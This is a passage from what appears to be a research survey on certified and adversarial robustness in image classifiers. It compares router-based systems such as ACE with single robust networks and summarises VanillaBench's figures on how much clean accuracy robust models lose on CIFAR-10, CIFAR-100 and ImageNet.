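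Routers could still be useful, since they could use the same new components. If the entropy router again kept 87% of the clean-accuracy advantage and 67% of the certificates, the new pair would reach about 89% clean accuracy and certify 35% at radius 1.0. This is an extrapolation, since neither Horváth and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested such a pair, and the shares might well be different for a network that receives denoised images.

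Sun and colleagues tested their router with stronger experts, and the results are some direct evidence that better components help a router. One of these experts was a 2025 network that they describe as the best at large radii.

ACE's result also looks weaker against newer single networks. The best ones in the study by Kaulen and colleagues reach about 82% clean and 64% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Suppose each input were sent at random to either such a network or the ordinary network with 97.25% clean accuracy, with the odds set to match ACE's clean accuracy of 90.1%. This would certify about 30%, slightly more than ACE's 27.5%, without a router. The single networks were tuned on the test set, which inflates their scores, so it is safer to treat the two results as equal.

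Routers could raise clean accuracy most where certified networks remain inaccurate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best single networks in the same study have only about 55% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the two deterministic networks of Hu and colleagues have 57% and 41%. The smoothed model with σ = 0.5 is much more accurate, but its certificates are slower to compute. If the deterministic networks were paired with a core network that has 91% clean accuracy, there would be a gap of 34 to 50 points that a router could narrow. But the router would need a deterministic certificate too, or the system would again require the slower computation of smoothing.

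### Clean accuracy still lost to robustness

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose by comparing each of 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary image classifiers. It assesses robustness by accuracy under AutoAttack and reports no certified accuracy. Its newest robust model dates from 2024.

| Dataset and perturbation | Mean clean accuracy, robust models | Best ordinary model | Mean loss against best | Mean loss against similar architecture |
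|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 99.5% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 99.5% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 96.1% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 91.0% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training itself, because the best ordinary models often have larger or newer designs. It is still approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture when no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the mean loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean is 87.5%.

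The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has shrunk on ImageNet. Robust models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below that year's best ordinary model. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, 13.7 points below that year's best.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the hardest setting, certified networks have a clean accuracy of about 55%. This is about 44 points below the best ordinary model, compared with an average gap of 12 points for the models in *VanillaBench*.

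On all three ℓ∞ benchmarks, the robust model with the highest clean accuracy appears to be a blend of two classifiers. The smallest drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.3 points, which *VanillaBench* credits to MixedNUTS. However, the clean accuracy used to calculate it, 95.23%, is that of the earlier blend with a mixing network, while MixedNUTS has 95.19%. The smallest drops on CIFAR-100 (10.9 points) and ImageNet (9.5 points) also match the clean accuracies that Bai and colleagues report for their blends. None of these blends has a certificate, so there is still no equivalent result for certified models.
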